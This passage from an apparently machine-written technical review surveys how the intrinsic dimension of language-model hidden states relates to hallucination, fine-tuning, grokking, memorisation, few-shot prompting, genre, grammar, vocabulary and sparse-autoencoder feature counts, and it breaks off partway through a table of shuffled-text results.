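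A version that needs only one answer worked much less well. Wang, Wei and colleagues computed the effective rank of an answer's hidden states over every three consecutive layers and averaged the results. The average was about 1.9 for almost every answer, right or wrong, and the AUROC was about 0.57. They argue that the randomness in generating a single answer hides the model's lack of knowledge. *D-Score* (2026) also uses a single text, but measures how many directions the hidden states of its tokens use. The rationale is that a model processing a false claim may have to represent both the claim and its own doubt about it.

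Sampling several answers cannot reveal every error. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its effective rank and semantic entropy will both be low.

The reported scores are probably too high as well, because Wang, Wei and colleagues used ROUGE-L to decide which answers were correct. In *The Illusion of Progress*, which used its own adaptation of effective rank, replacing ROUGE-L with the language-model judge lowered the average AUROC from 0.765 to 0.638 on Llama 3.1 8B and to 0.611 on Mistral 7B. Effective rank also correlated strongly with answer length, at 0.76 and 0.80. When the prompts included examples, effective rank scored 0.678 and 0.697 under the judge's labels, and the length of a single answer scored almost as high, at 0.671 and 0.693.

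## Dimension of text the model has been trained on

Comparing right answers with wrong ones means comparing different texts. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new material, allows a more controlled test of familiarity because researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the same passages before and after it. In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowers local ID on text like the training material and hardly changes it on other text. Their other experiments suggest that the fall comes from learning patterns shared by many texts rather than memorising particular ones.

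### The same text before and after fine-tuning

The main experiment used RoBERTa-base, a model with an ambient dimension of 768, trained to predict masked words from the text on both sides. Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned it for five passes over 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel. They then ran 7,000 other MultiWOZ passages through the original and fine-tuned models, removed exact duplicates among the final-layer hidden states, and sampled 60,000 tokens. For each token, they applied TwoNN only to its 128 nearest neighbours.

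Fine-tuning lowered the average local ID of MultiWOZ tokens by 1.19 standard deviations. In the original model, half of the tokens had a local ID between about 5.5 and 8, so the fall was probably around two dimensions. On Wikipedia and on Reddit comments about the car maker Tesla, the average moved by only 0.10 and 0.08 standard deviations. Ruppik and colleagues also tried other training material and another model, GPT-2 medium, which predicts the next token:

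| Model | Fine-tuned on | Local ID on that dataset | Local ID on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | MultiWOZ | Lower | Almost unchanged on Wikipedia and Reddit |
| RoBERTa | Reddit | Lower | Almost unchanged on MultiWOZ and another dialogue dataset |
| GPT-2 | MultiWOZ | Lower | Almost unchanged on Wikipedia and Reddit |
| GPT-2 | Wikipedia | Lower | Higher on MultiWOZ and Reddit |

Fine-tuning on Reddit comments lowered their intrinsic dimension but did not change that of MultiWOZ, so the original result does not depend on anything specific to MultiWOZ.

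Local ID fell by about the same amount on passages from the training material as on passages the model had never seen, so the fall depended on the kind of text and not on whether the model had trained on the particular passage. Ruppik and colleagues suggest that ID might help detect which data a model has trained on. On this evidence, it might show that a model had trained on MultiWOZ, but not which conversations it had seen.

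A fall of two dimensions may also reflect very small changes in the hidden states. When Ruppik and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate, the estimates rose by more than one. Fine-tuning could lower the estimates by drawing together tokens that play the same role in similar sentences. Repeating the comparison with farther neighbours would show whether the estimates also fall at larger distances.

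### Memorising sums does not lower the dimension

Some small networks first memorise their training problems and only much later learn to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. Ruppik and colleagues studied it by training a two-layer language model from scratch on addition modulo 197, where totals start again from zero at 197, so 155 + 88 gives 46. When trained on 10% or 15% of all possible sums, the model answered those sums almost perfectly but did not learn to solve the rest within 60,000 steps. When trained on 25% or more, it learned to solve nearly all of the remaining sums.

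In all these runs, the mean local ID of the training sums rose over the first few thousand steps. It then dropped in the models that learned to solve new sums and stayed mostly flat in those that did not. Both groups had trained on the same sums thousands of times and almost always got them right, so familiarity alone did not lower the ID.

Ruppik and colleagues say the drop predicts grokking, though it coincided with the rise in accuracy on new sums. Two later papers disagree about the order of events. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) measured the participation ratio of hidden states and found that it halved after 15,000 to 25,000 steps of training on modular addition, whereas the network began to solve new sums only after 250,000 to 500,000 steps. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) measured the effective rank of the vectors that represent the input tokens and found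 that it kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the network could solve new problems.

Kazanskii and Truong measured different things and also chose different milestones. Kazanskii dated the collapse by its halfway point, while Truong used the point where the rank settled near its lowest value, which comes later. The timing also depends on the network's design. In one of Truong's models, 87% of the fall in rank was complete when the model began to solve new problems. Adding a standard normalisation step reduced this to 25%.

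Kazanskii also tested whether lower dimension helps cause generalisation, by adding a penalty for variance outside a chosen number of directions. With the best settings, the network learned modular addition in about 7,000 steps instead of 362,000. This is rare experimental evidence of causation, but it does not isolate the effect of dimension. The penalty also drew neighbouring hidden states closer together, and targets from 16 to 64 directions all worked well, while targets of 8 or fewer made learning slower and less reliable.

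### Overfitting and falling dimension

ID can also rise as a model becomes more familiar with its training data. Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, to sort remarks from conversations into seven emotion classes. The mean local ID fell from about 9.94 to 7.25 during the first pass over the data, then climbed to about 8 by the end of the eighth. During those later passes, the model's loss on held-out remarks rose strongly, a sign of overfitting. Its accuracy improved on rare emotions but fell on common ones.

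Another task required a model to track what a user wanted during a conversation. Loss on held-out conversations was lowest after 7,500 batches, which would normally be a reason to stop training. But accuracy kept improving, and local ID kept falling, until about 25,000 batches. In this case, local ID was a better guide than loss to when to stop training, and measuring it required no labelled examples.

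### Low-dimensional text is easier to memorise

In the fine-tuning experiments, ID was lower after training. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) instead examines whether a passage's ID predicts how readily a model memorises it.

The Pile, the training data for the GPT-Neo models in the study, already contains many repeated passages, and Arnold did not add more. Arnold took 150-token passages, grouped by their number of copies, from an earlier study's sample. Arnold gave the beginning of each passage to four models with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters, and counted the passage as memorised by a model if it reproduced the rest word for word.

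Arnold applied TwoNN to BERT's representations, not those of the GPT-Neo models, to estimate a prompt-level ID for each passage. A passage from a privacy policy had an ID of 2.08, and a description of lakeside towns had an ID of 9.07. These values are rough, since 150 tokens is well below the 500 or so that Viswanathan and colleagues needed for a reliable estimate.

Among passages with fewer than 10 copies, all four models memorised low-ID passages more often than high-ID ones. With 10 to 99 copies, the larger models showed the same pattern more weakly, but the small models memorised high-ID passages slightly more often. With 100 to 999 copies, ID made almost no difference. Arnold averaged over 25 groups of passages at each level of repetition but did not report the averages' uncertainty, so the slight reversal in small models could be noise.

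Memorisation cannot have caused the low ID in this study, because the study measured ID with BERT and memorisation in GPT-Neo. The low ID came first, and it may have made the passages easier to memorise. Finding that familiar passages have low ID in a fully trained model would therefore not show that familiarity had lowered it, since formulaic passages could have had a low ID from the start and become familiar more easily.

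Uncounted repetition could also explain Arnold's result. Arnold counted only exact copies, but notes that near-copies account for most memorised text in large corpora. A privacy policy may appear three times verbatim and hundreds of times with a different company name. If low-ID passages have more near-copies, their advantage in memorisation should be greatest when exact copies are few, which is the pattern Arnold found.

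*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) offers a related explanation for why Pythia models memorise some rare passages. Each training example adjusts the model's weights, which can undo what the model learned from other texts. The rare passages that the models memorised seem to have undergone less of this interference. Formulaic text might also undergo less interference because it resembles so much other text, though the study did not measure ID.

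### Examples in the prompt raise the dimension

A model can also become familiar with a task through solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji compared this method with fine-tuning on eight tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying news articles and answering multiple-choice questions. They used Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For fine-tuning, they trained small added matrices in four passes over 1,000 examples.

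They used TwoNN to estimate the corpus-level ID of the last tokens of 5,000 prompts at each layer, then averaged over the layers. These are the average results for all models and tasks:

| Method | Change in ID from no examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 50% |
| 1 example | +4.8 | 52% |
| 2 examples | +11 | 57% |
| 5 examples | +13 | 60% |
| 10 examples | +13 | 62% |
| Fine-tuning | +0.57 | 72% |

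The examples raised ID, while fine-tuning barely changed it. Fine-tuned models had the lower ID only for this reason, so the comparison is poor evidence that familiarity lowers ID.

In a separate experiment with up to 20 examples, Janapati and Ji found that ID usually rose until around 5 to 10 examples, then levelled off or fell. In five of six combinations of model and task, accuracy was at or near its highest where ID peaked. They suggest using the peak to decide how many examples to include. Yet fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy with hardly any increase in ID, so better answers do not require a higher ID.

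The examples should have made the models less uncertain about what the task required, and accuracy rose. If uncertainty raises corpus-level ID, the ID should have fallen, but it rose too. The most likely cause is variety in the examples rather than uncertainty. Janapati and Ji drew different examples at random for each prompt, so the last tokens could differ because of the examples as well as the questions. They showed that reusing some examples across prompts did not cause the levelling off. A more informative test would give every prompt the same examples, which would add familiarity with the task without adding variety.

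Doimo, Serra and colleagues came close to running this test in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and drew the examples from a pool of five per subject, so all questions on a subject shared the same examples when the prompt contained five. In Llama 3 8B, the peak ID rose only from 14 to 16.5, which fits the idea that varied examples produced much of the larger rise in the other study.

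### Fine-tuning can raise the dimension

Doimo and colleagues found a much larger effect from fine-tuning, which raised the peak ID to 21. Janapati and Ji had also tested Llama 3 8B on MMLU and found a lower ID after fine-tuning than with five examples. The two studies measured ID at different distances because Doimo and colleagues used GRIDE with the 16th and 32nd neighbours instead of TwoNN. The amount of training may also matter. When Janapati and Ji extended fine-tuning to 15 passes, ID sometimes fell at first but generally rose later. The models tended to overfit after about four passes, so the later rise resembles the one in the emotion classifier.

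Linear measures can rise too. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used the exponential of the von Neumann entropy of last-token hidden states. This measure rose steadily during supervised instruction tuning of a Llama 3.1 8B model, and fell during later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

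During the pretraining of OLMo 2 and Pythia models, this measure first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, and then shrank. In Pythia, the model's predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in its training data as the measure grew. Most of the improvement on factual questions came as it later shrank. Similarly, in the modular sums, dimension rose during memorisation and fell as the model learned something more general. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

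### Familiar text that is hard to predict

Fine-tuning on MultiWOZ makes its conversations more familiar to the model, but it should also make their words easier to predict. Ruppik and colleagues did not compare local ID with surprisal or predictive entropy, so either change could explain the fall in ID. Their other experiments give some reason to distinguish ID from both measures. The memorised sums had a high ID although the model answered them almost perfectly, and in the conversation-tracking task ID kept falling after the held-out loss had begun to rise. Neither result is a direct test, because the hidden states for the sums came from every token, including unpredictable numbers, and the loss in the conversation-tracking task measured classification errors rather than next-word surprisal.

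MultiWOZ could be used for a better test of whether familiarity or predictability lowers local ID. Its conversations include booking reference numbers, which appear in familiar sentences but consist of arbitrary letters and digits. After fine-tuning, a model should be able to predict that a reference number is coming, but not which characters it will contain. If familiarity lowers local ID, the ID should fall at these positions as much as elsewhere, but if predictability lowers it, the ID should fall mainly where the next word has become easier to predict.

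## Perplexity, grammar and vocabulary as explanations of dimension

Viswanathan and colleagues found that surprisal correlates with intrinsic dimension (ID) among prompts, but the correlation could come from grammar, vocabulary or repetitiveness, which also vary between kinds of text. Domenichelli and colleagues compared perplexity and grammar as predictors of local ID, and grammar predicted it much better. Vocabulary is harder to rule out, because the number of different words in a collection can by itself raise or lower an ID estimate.

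### Perplexity and local dimension

Domenichelli and colleagues ran 2,000 prose excerpts from the Pile through Pythia 6.9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland, and estimated their local ID against 15,000 reference excerpts. The ESS values were large, averaging 108 in Pythia's middle layer, whereas the MLE gave an average of 27 for the same excerpts. These are the rank correlations between local ID and perplexity:

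| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Apertus 8B | −0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Less predictable excerpts therefore tended to have a higher ID in the middle layers, as the hypothesis about uncertainty implies. But squaring the middle-layer correlations suggests that perplexity accounts for only about 24% of the variation in Qwen's ID rankings, 14% in Pythia's and 3% in Apertus's.

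Excerpt length may explain why ID and perplexity show almost no relation in the early layers. In those layers, the number of words was the best predictor of ID in all three models, and longer excerpts had a higher ID. Longer excerpts also tend to have lower perplexity, because the model has more context for the later words. On their own, these two tendencies would make the correlation negative, so they could hide a weak positive relation.

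Domenichelli and colleagues find it intriguing that the correlation is stronger in the middle layers than in the late ones, which are closer to the model's prediction. One possible reason is that perplexity is the wrong measure of uncertainty for late layers. In those layers, the last token's hidden state mostly serves to predict the token after the excerpt, while perplexity is based on the average surprisal of the tokens inside it. The predictive entropy at the last token would be a closer match to what that state is used for.

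### Grammar as a predictor

To test the competing explanation, Domenichelli and colleagues described each excerpt with 46 numbers. Most came from an automatic grammatical analysis and included the shares of nouns and pronouns, the average word length and the depth of the sentence structure. Three others measured how common the excerpt's tokens were. The researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict local ID from these numbers. Each tree sorts the excerpts into small groups and predicts the average local ID of each group.

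They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in ID that the predictions account for, using excerpts held out from training. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the overall average for every excerpt scores 0. Anything worse than that is negative. For comparison, they also trained forests on the weighted frequencies of 46 common words and on the logarithm of perplexity alone:

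| Model, middle layer | 46 linguistic features | 46 common words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.51 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.08 |

The perplexity scores are misleadingly low because each tree could keep splitting until its groups contained only two excerpts. When perplexity is the only input, a tree predicts an excerpt's ID from a few others with almost the same perplexity, and their IDs vary widely for other reasons. In Pythia's early layer, this produced an R² of −0.29, much worse than ignoring perplexity. A smooth curve fitted to the same data should have an R² of roughly the square of the correlation, or about 0.14 for Pythia, 0.24 for Qwen and 0.03 for Apertus in the middle layers.

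An easier task confirms that perplexity has some predictive value. Domenichelli and colleagues trained forests to distinguish the fifth of excerpts with the lowest ID from the fifth with the highest. Perplexity alone reached an AUROC of 0.75 in Pythia, 0.85 in Qwen and 0.66 in Apertus, while the linguistic features reached at least 0.95 in all three.

Grammar is still a much better predictor. Removing the three measures of word frequency hardly changed the R², and removing length, sentence count and word length lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.03 in the middle layers. It is unclear how much the grammar and perplexity explanations overlap, since conversational and technical writing differ in both. A regression that included both would show whether perplexity improves the prediction once the kind of text is known.

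### Which excerpts have a high local dimension

In the middle layers of all three models, excerpts with more common nouns and longer words had a lower ID. In Pythia and Qwen, excerpts with more pronouns had a higher ID. IDs in Pythia ranged from 44, for the title of a pharmacology paper about blood levels of two antibiotics, to 199, for "In other news: I've re-discovered my love for Bismuth."

Most readers would find the title more obscure, but the Pile contains many biomedical papers, which follow a fairly standard form. The sentence about bismuth has simple grammar and mostly common words, but it could come from a blog about chemistry, medicine or jewellery. If high ID indicates uncertainty here, the uncertainty is about what kind of text this is and has little to do with rare words.

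Whether Pythia had trained on an excerpt made no visible difference to the excerpt's ID. The 2,000 excerpts came from the Pile's training split, which was also the source of Pythia's training data. Domenichelli and colleagues took another 2,000 from the test split, in similar proportions from each source. In Pythia's middle layer, the average ID was 108.1 for the first set and 107.8 for the second, and a classifier that used three estimators at three layers could not distinguish the sets. This fits the fine-tuning experiments, in which local ID fell equally on passages the model had trained on and new passages of the same kind.

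The effect of neighbourhood size also suggests that local ID reflects the kind of text. In Pythia's middle layer, the linguistic features predicted ID with an R² of 0.17 when the estimate used 10 neighbours and 0.51 when it used 2,000. Larger neighbourhoods make the estimate more stable, which helps any predictor. Also, 2,000 neighbours are more than an eighth of the reference set, so excerpts of the same genre share many neighbours and should get similar IDs.

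### Scientific prose and personal stories

Genre has a similar effect when the point cloud consists of all the tokens of one text. This method became known through its use in detecting machine-written text. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) found in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* that human writing had a dimension of about 9 in several languages and machine writing about 1.5 less. Pedashenko and colleagues note that this gap has narrowed with newer models.

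In the texts that Pedashenko and colleagues studied, scientific and medical prose averaged 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopaedia articles 8 to 9, and essays, forum posts and stories 9 to 10.5. Papers from the medical database PubMed had the lowest dimension, and short stories written in response to prompts had the highest. The order was nearly the same in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and RoBERTa. (Tulchinskii and colleagues had found almost no difference between Wikipedia articles, stories and answers to questions.)

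Average surprisal explains little of these differences, since dimension correlated only weakly with the model's loss per token. Dimension correlated more clearly with the loss when it was not divided by the number of tokens, but that loss seems to be a sum over tokens, which grows with length however predictable the text is.

Repetition is a more likely reason for the low dimension of scientific prose. A paper about one drug names that drug repeatedly, while a story moves between people, places and feelings. In Gemma, dimension correlated at 0.47 with the variety of words in a text and at −0.40 with the share of content words that neighbouring sentences had in common. Measures of syntax were much less informative.

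Repetition could lower the estimated dimension because of how the estimator works. Pedashenko and colleagues found that a token is closer to its nearest neighbour when that neighbour is another copy of the same token. As the persistent homology estimator samples more points, it more often picks two copies of the same token, which need only a short link. The total length of the links connecting the points therefore grows slowly, and the estimate is low.

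Simplified texts support this explanation because their subject stays the same. Pedashenko and colleagues compared elementary, intermediate and advanced versions of 189 texts. The average dimension rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions to about 12.5 for the advanced ones, which repeat fewer words. They conclude that genre matters more than reading level, but the gap between elementary and advanced versions is at least as large as the one between scientific papers and stories.

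### Does style cause the difference?

Pedashenko and colleagues also compared dimension with the activity of features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Features for formal, academic writing were associated with low dimension, and features for personal, emotional or narrative writing with high dimension. The team then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 40 human-written texts to match the descriptions of 11 such features.

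The original texts had an average dimension of 8.0. Rewriting them to match the four high-dimension features raised the average to between 8.9 and 9.6. Of the seven low-dimension features, one lowered the average, two raised it and four had no clear effect. The experiment supports the claim that narrative and personal style raises dimension, but not the claim that academic style lowers it. The originals' dimension may have had little room to fall, since their average was already close to that of scientific prose. The rewriting must also have changed the vocabulary, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of style from that of word choice.

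A spelling experiment comes closer to separating repetition from surprise. In one version, Pedashenko and colleagues replaced 20% of letters at random with look-alike characters. A second version made the same number of replacements on average but gave every copy of a word the same misspelling. In a third, they shuffled the inner letters of each word, again treating every copy alike. These are the median dimensions:

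| Change to the text | Gemma | Qwen | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Look-alike letters, varying between copies | 9.5 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| Look-alike letters, same in every copy | 8.9 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Shuffled inner letters, same in every copy | 11.2 | 10.3 | 9.1 |

All three changes should make the text harder to predict, but look-alike letters lowered the dimension in RoBERTa. Consistent misspellings gave a lower dimension than varying ones in every model, as the repetition account predicts. Surprisal could also contribute to this difference, because a consistent misspelling is easier to predict when it recurs. Repetition cannot explain why look-alike letters raised the dimension most in Gemma and Qwen, since they preserve repetition as well as consistent misspellings do.

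Text generated at different temperatures gives some further support to surprisal as an explanation of dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues had two versions of Qwen 3 8B continue 1,000 prompts at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Higher temperatures make a model choose less probable words more often. The base model often repeated itself at low temperatures, and its dimension rose fastest as the repetition stopped. The version trained to follow instructions did not have this problem, but its dimension still rose steadily with temperature.

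### Sentences with nearly the same words

Controlled sentences remove most differences in vocabulary and genre. Baroni and colleagues built large sets of English sentence pairs, each with an easier and a harder version, and used TwoNN to estimate the corpus-level ID of their last tokens in six models. They tested three contrasts:

- **Coordination and subordination.** The easier sentences link four clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". The harder ones use "that" instead, which places each clause inside the one before.
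- **Right branching and centre embedding.** "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" is easier than "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", where one clause interrupts the other.
- **Clear and ambiguous attachment.** In "the boy of the mother who gave birth", only the mother can have given birth. In "the friend of the mother who gave birth", it could be either.

The harder version had higher average surprisal for every contrast and every model. It usually had a higher ID too, but in different layers:

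| Harder version | Extra surprisal per token | Difference in ID |
|---|---|---|
| Subordination | 0.24 to 0.76 nats | Higher from around the middle-layer peak onwards |
| Centre embedding | 0.14 to 0.40 nats | Higher before the peak, then equal or lower |
| Ambiguous attachment | 0.02 to 0.11 nats | Slightly higher at most layers |

The contrast with the smallest difference in surprisal also had a small difference in ID, so the two measures partly agree. But average surprisal is a single value for each set of sentences, while the effect of centre embedding on ID changes with depth. After the peak, the less surprising right-branching sentences had the higher ID in four of the six models.

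Baroni and colleagues suggest that this reversal depends on where each sentence ends. Right-branching and subordinated sentences end inside the embedded clause, so the last token's hidden state may still represent the nesting, whereas centre-embedded sentences have returned to the main clause by then. Another sentence type, as in "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", also ends in the main clause and did not have the late rise in ID, as this explanation predicts.

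The effect of subordination is the best evidence that grammar itself can change ID, because the paired sentences differ only in whether they use "and" or "that". The difference in ID was clear in every model when sentences had four clauses, but slight or absent when they had two. Grammatical complexity and surprisal also rise together in these pairs, so we cannot tell from them which of the two raises ID.

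Surprisal and ID differ more clearly when the sentence sets are compared with one another. In all six models, the right-branching sentences had higher average surprisal than the subordinated ones (7.74 against 5.65 nats in Llama 3 8B, for example) but a lower peak ID. The right-branching sentences have 8 words and the subordinated ones about 18, and length has opposite effects on the two measures. More context lowers average surprisal by making later words easier to predict, but it raises ID by giving the last token more to represent.

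### Nouns, prepositions and vocabulary

Vocabulary can create a difference in ID that looks grammatical. Osman and colleagues compared 10,000 Wikipedia passages ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions. In Qwen 3 8B, the noun passages had a much higher ID at nearly every layer. This result does not by itself show that nouns have a higher ID because their meanings are more varied.

But the noun passages ended in more than 2,600 different words, while the preposition passages ended in only about 43. When Osman and colleagues used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, matched for frequency and with 400 passages per word, the order reversed and prepositions had the higher ID.

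The reversal follows from which points end up as neighbours. Suppose a cloud contains $N$ hidden states, one from each passage, and the passages end in $n$ different words that are all equally common. Each word then ends

$$m = \frac{N}{n}$$

passages, so every point has $m-1$ others with the same final word. Suppose also that hidden states for the same word are closer to each other than to those for other words. A point's nearest neighbours will then be passages ending in the same word, until there are none left.

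Osman and colleagues used GRIDE with the $k/2$-th and $k$-th neighbours, which gives three cases:

- If $k < m$, both neighbours have the same final word as the point. Osman and colleagues call this the **local regime**. The estimate measures how the hidden states for one word vary with context.
- If $k/2 \ge m$, both neighbours have a different final word. In this **global regime**, the estimate measures how different words are arranged relative to one another.
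- In between, the nearer neighbour can have the same final word but the farther one cannot, so the estimate mixes the two.

The switch begins when $k = m$. Substituting $N/n$ for $m$ gives

$$n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

With 10,000 passages and $k = 128$, the switch begins at about 78 different words and ends at about 156. It begins at 625 words with $k = 16$ and at about 20 with $k = 512$. The same collection can therefore be in the local regime at one scale and the global regime at another.

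The rule also gives the smallest possible share of neighbours with a different final word:

$$\rho_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{m-1}{k}\right).$$

In the unmatched comparison, each noun ended fewer than four passages on average, so about 98% of a typical point's 128 neighbours had to come from other nouns. Each preposition ended about 230 passages on average, enough to fill a neighbourhood, though rarer prepositions would have had fewer. The comparison was therefore mostly between the differences among nouns and the variation of single prepositions across contexts. With 400 passages per word, both classes were in the local regime. Prepositions had a higher ID there, plausibly because a word like "of" depends more on its context than a word like "river" does.

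### How well the rule holds

Osman and colleagues tested the rule at six scales on their sets of noun-ending passages. ID changed regime where the formula predicts, and the formula has no adjustable parameters. They found the same change with the MLE, in seven other models, and with passages ending in a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words. All the passages came from English Wikipedia, so the rule still needs testing on other kinds of text.

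The assumption that hidden states cluster by word is nearly exact in the early and middle layers, where almost all of a point's closest neighbours shared its final word. In the last layers, that share fell to 20–40% in the sets with the most nouns, which is still far above chance.

This loosening can produce a false peak. For a set at the switch between the two regimes, ID started near the low values of the local regime and rose sharply in the late layers to the high values of the global regime. Osman and colleagues attribute this second peak to the change of regime. The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so vocabulary does not explain it. The late peaks found in some other studies are more suspect, although ordinary passages end in words of very unequal frequency, which should make the switch less sharp.

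Repeated words may also affect comparisons within a document. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, estimated local ID for the words of long documents in four models. The ID of function words (pronouns, prepositions and words like "the") peaked in earlier layers than that of content words, and fell again sooner. A simple classifier given only a word's local ID at each layer of the four models told the two classes apart 85% of the time, compared with 59% when its inputs were shuffled.

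Vallisa and colleagues conclude that local geometry encodes a word's grammatical role independently of which word it is. But a document of 1,200 words may contain "the" 60 times and most of its nouns only once or twice, so the classifier could have learned how many close copies a word has nearby. Testing it on nouns that occur as often as "the" and on prepositions that occur only once would show whether it relies on grammar or repetition.

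### A hypothetical comparison of familiar and unfamiliar text

The following example is an inference from Osman and colleagues' rule, because they did not study unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a researcher tests whether unfamiliar text has a higher ID by comparing 10,000 encyclopaedia passages with 10,000 entries from a wind farm's maintenance logs. The model was trained on plenty of encyclopaedia text but no maintenance logs. The encyclopaedia passages end in 2,500 different words, with 4 passages per word. The log entries end in only 50 different words, such as "gearbox" and "blade", with 200 entries per word.

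At $k = 128$, at least 98% of an encyclopaedia passage's neighbours end in a different word from the passage, while all of a log entry's neighbours can end in the same word as the entry. The encyclopaedia passages are in the global regime and the log entries in the local one, so the logs will probably have a lower ID. The logs would be in the local regime however familiar they were, but the researcher might report that unfamiliar text has a lower dimension. The result could be reversed if the unfamiliar text were a gazetteer of obscure villages and the familiar text were children's stories with few different final words.

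Repeating the estimate at a larger scale would help expose the problem. At $k = 512$, the nearer of the two neighbours is the 256th, which is beyond the 200 entries that share a final word, so both collections are in the global regime. If the difference shrinks or reverses at this scale, it probably came from vocabulary. A better design would match the final words in the two collections, for example by finding 25 words that each end 400 passages in both. Measuring the same passages before and after fine-tuning avoids the problem because the vocabulary cannot change.

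Matching the final words may not be enough, because texts can cluster for other reasons. Osman and colleagues point out that specialised texts might form a tighter cluster than general ones. Two log entries about the same gearbox fault could be near neighbours even if they end in different words.

### Rare kinds of text in a reference set

The same counting argument may apply to local ID. Domenichelli and colleagues cut their excerpts at the end of a sentence, so the last token is usually a full stop or similar mark. The variety of final words is therefore unlikely to explain their results, but the variety of kinds of text could.

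Suppose that 2,000 of the 15,000 reference excerpts are biomedical and only 300 are recipes. All 1,000 neighbours of a biomedical excerpt can be biomedical, but at least 700 of a recipe's neighbours must be other kinds of text. If kinds of text behave as words do, the recipe will have a higher local ID because its neighbourhood spans several genres. This could partly explain why pharmacology titles had a low ID.

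A rare kind of text would then seem to have a high dimension because the model is unfamiliar with it, but the cause would be the small number of similar texts in the reference set, which the researcher chooses. The reference set in this study came from Pythia's training data, so a text that was rare in one was probably rare in the other. Excerpts kept similar rankings when Domenichelli and colleagues drew new reference samples, but every sample came from the same mixture. Adding several thousand recipes to the reference set, without retraining the model, would show which kind of rarity matters. If the recipes' ID fell, their high ID had come from the reference set and not from the model's unfamiliarity with recipes.

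## Corrupted inputs activate more learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) counts the active features in a single hidden state without comparing it to neighbours or a reference set. Shuffling a text, scrambling an image or adding typos raises this count, according to two papers from one research group. But an SAE learns its features from a training set, so the count could rise because the SAE represents unfamiliar hidden states poorly, even if the model uses no more directions than before.

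### What the feature count measures

An SAE of the usual design turns a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{z}$, then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\mathbf{z}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts $W$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $D$ to minimise

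$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1,$$

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero, and L0 is the number that are not zero.

L0 counts the directions that the SAE uses to rebuild one hidden state, while intrinsic dimension (ID) counts the directions along which many hidden states vary. Suppose the same 20 features are active in every hidden state, always in the same proportions, and only their overall strength changes. L0 is 20, but the hidden states lie on a line, so their ID is 1. Conversely, 1,000 hidden states with only 10 active features each could together span hundreds of directions if the features differ from one state to the next.

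L0 also depends on which features the SAE has learned. A hidden state that points north-east takes one feature if the SAE has a north-east feature, and two if it has only north and east. The size of the SAE matters too. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared seven SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. From the smallest to the largest, representational capacity grew 15.6-fold, but causal capacity, which reflects influence on the model's output, grew only 4.35-fold. Many of the extra features in a large SAE may therefore have little effect on the output.

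### Shuffled words and scrambled images

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, trained one SAE for each of the 12 layers of Pythia 160M, using ordinary educational web pages. They then cut texts into groups of 30, 10, 6, 2 or 1 words and shuffled the groups. These are the average L0 values for five of the layers:

| Layer | Normal text | 30-word groups | 10-word groups | 6-word groups | 2-word groups | Single words |
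|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 80.2 | 91.5 | 130.4 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 41.4 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 14.9 |

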